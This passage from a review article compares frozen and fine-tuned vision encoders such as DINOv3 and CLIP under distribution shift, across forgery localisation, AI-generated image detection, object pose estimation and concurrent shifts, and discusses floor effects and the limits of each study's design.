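The noise and blur levels aren't equally severe either. If the noise variance of 23 refers to the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, its standard deviation is under 5 levels, which is hard to see. The strongest blur uses a window 23 pixels wide, wider than one of DINOv3's patches. The experiment shows this task is sensitive to blur but provides little evidence about strong noise.

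LoRA's advantage under distortion is also inconsistent. Under noise, the fully fine-tuned ViT-L loses slightly less than either LoRA version. Under blur, the rank-64 version loses almost as much as the fully fine-tuned one (0.552 against 0.559), and only the rank-32 version loses clearly less. Repeated training runs would show whether rank causes the difference between the two LoRA versions.

### Detecting AI-generated images

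A related forensic task is to decide whether a whole image is AI-generated. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) put the same kind of classifier on several frozen encoders and tested them on images from five generators absent from training. The average AUROC was 98.8 for DINOv3, 94.7 for DINOv2, 88.1 for CLIP and 84.7 for MAE.

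Adapting DINOv3 could help or hurt, depending on when training stopped. The second column gives the average for the five unseen generators.

| DINOv3 version | Images like the training set | Unseen generators |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| LoRA, end of training | 99.9 | 97.6 |
| LoRA, stopped by validation on similar images | 99.9 | 95.0 |
| LoRA, stopped by validation on images from another source | 99.9 | 99.7 |

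Two of the adapted versions do worse on new generators, but this can't be seen in the in-distribution scores, which barely differ. Freezing avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee a good result on every new source. The frozen model reached only 79.9 on Chameleon, the outside dataset used to choose the best LoRA version.

The finished detector, which uses LoRA, lost much less accuracy than its rivals under blur, noise and compression. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 has some tolerance to such corruption because its pretraining included blurred and rescaled images. Corruption may also harm detection less than forgery localisation, because a detector can combine evidence from the whole picture and doesn't have to find the exact border of an edit.

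### Object pose and the floor effect

Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026), in *PoseBench*, tested whether frozen features reveal an object's orientation. For each of 125 objects, the program compares an image with 162 computer-rendered views, called templates, and retrieves the five with the most similar features. A retrieved view that differs from the true orientation by an angle $\theta_i$ has a relevance of $1-\theta_i/\pi$. The program adds these up with more weight on the first results:

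$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{1-\theta_i/\pi}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Dividing by the highest possible sum gives a score called nDCG, with a maximum of 1. The researchers tested each encoder first on rendered views and then on real photographs, where lighting, background and hidden parts make the task harder. The table shows results for last-layer features, with a correction that smooths the scores of templates in similar orientations.

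| Encoder family | Templates | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.736 | 0.195 |
| MAE | 0.925 | 0.713 | 0.213 |
| DINOv3 | 0.912 | 0.692 | 0.220 |
| CLIP | 0.904 | 0.634 | 0.270 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.841 | 0.571 | 0.270 |
| Original DINO | 0.918 | 0.626 | 0.292 |
| DeiT III (supervised) | 0.879 | 0.524 | 0.355 |

DINOv2 has a smaller gap than the supervised ViT, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The original DINO scores better than the supervised ViT on both kinds of image but has a larger gap, so self-supervised training doesn't always reduce the gap.

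MAE does much better here than in the frozen ImageNet tests. Orientation depends on how an object's parts are arranged, and MAE has to preserve such detail to fill in the hidden patches. Again, the best encoder depends on the cue the task requires.

Yeasmin and colleagues grouped the photographs by how much of the object was visible. DeiT III's score stayed between 0.53 and 0.57 even when most of the object was hidden. They warn that this stability is a floor effect, since DeiT III already scored so low on fully visible objects that its score could not fall much further.

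Random guessing also scores well above zero. A completely random orientation has an average relevance of about 0.30, and the average is higher for symmetrical objects because several views count as correct. Suppose guessing scores 0.50 on some test, and occlusion lowers encoder A's score from 0.80 to 0.65 and encoder B's from 0.55 to 0.52. B loses only 0.03, but that is 60% of its margin over guessing. A loses half of its margin and still scores much higher than B.

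The cross-hospital radiograph test shows a milder version of the problem. On ChestX-ray14, the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet labels had the smallest drop at 512 pixels (0.9 points), but also the lowest AUROC at the new hospital. Robustness results should therefore include the scores before and after the shift, and the score from guessing.

### Several shifts at once

Real images often differ from the training images in more than one way. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) built training sets with up to three problems: an irrelevant attribute that usually matched the label, rare attribute values, and missing attribute values. They used controlled datasets of simple shapes, toys, faces and clothes, as well as the real datasets iWildCam (wildlife), FMoW (satellite images) and Camelyon17 (tumour images).

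| Approach | Controlled datasets | Real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Four architectures, trained from scratch | 57.3 | 51.0 |
| Same architectures, pretrained on ImageNet | 80.7 | 67.0 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained, with AutoAugment | 85.9 | 70.3 |
| Seven vision-language models, zero-shot | 82.3 | 32.2 |

Pretraining on ImageNet raised average accuracy on both controlled and real data. The zero-shot models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, did about as well as the pretrained networks on controlled data but far worse on real data. Results on simple controlled images can therefore be a poor guide to how a model will do on specialised ones. The tasks also differ in difficulty and number of classes, so distribution shift isn't the only cause of the 50-point drop.

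The study tested no DINO encoders, so these results don't apply directly to them. CLIP scored 50% on Camelyon17, no better than guessing between its two classes, but the same features might still contain information that a probe could use. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on one set of simple shapes ranged from 49% to 86%, depending on the wording of the prompt.

When an irrelevant attribute matched the label during training, zero-shot models did better than most fine-tuned methods, even those pretrained on ImageNet. Unlike a linear probe, a zero-shot model doesn't learn from the biased labels.

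### What the study designs can compare

Features learned from ordinary photographs were useful for several different tasks, including analysing nerve images and estimating object orientation. Newer or larger encoders weren't reliably better. In PoseBench, when each encoder used its best layer, DINOv3's ViT-S, with 21 million parameters, scored 0.777 on real photographs, about the same as the 0.771 scored by DINOv2's larger ViT-g.

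The studies are less consistent about freezing, and their designs explain part of the disagreement.

| Task | Frozen DINO encoder | Trained or adapted rival | Frozen and trained versions compared under shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | DINOv3 7B | Fine-tuned ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B | No, only fine-tuned networks |
| Corneal nerves | DINO, DINOv2, DINOv3 | Fine-tuned DINO, DeepGrading | Yes, on a second dataset |
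| Forgery localisation | None | DINOv3 with LoRA or full fine-tuning, specialised detectors | No |
| AI-generated images | DINOv2, DINOv3 | DINOv3 with LoRA | Yes, on unseen generators |
| Object pose | DINO, DINOv2, DINOv3 | None | No, only frozen encoders |
| Several shifts at once | None | Networks trained from scratch or fine-tuned | No |

Only two of the six studies test, on images from a new source, the same DINO encoder both frozen and adapted. Fine-tuning did better on corneal nerve images, while the result for AI-generated images depended on the checkpoint. Neither study includes a supervised network matched for size and pretraining data, so they can't separate the effect of freezing from that of self-supervised learning.

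Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues could fill much of this gap with the data from their chest-radiograph study. They could train a probe on a frozen DINOv3 ViT-B using MIMIC-CXR, then test it on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert alongside their fine-tuned ViT-Bs. That would compare freezing, fine-tuning and supervised pretraining in networks of the same size, on images from the same new hospitals.
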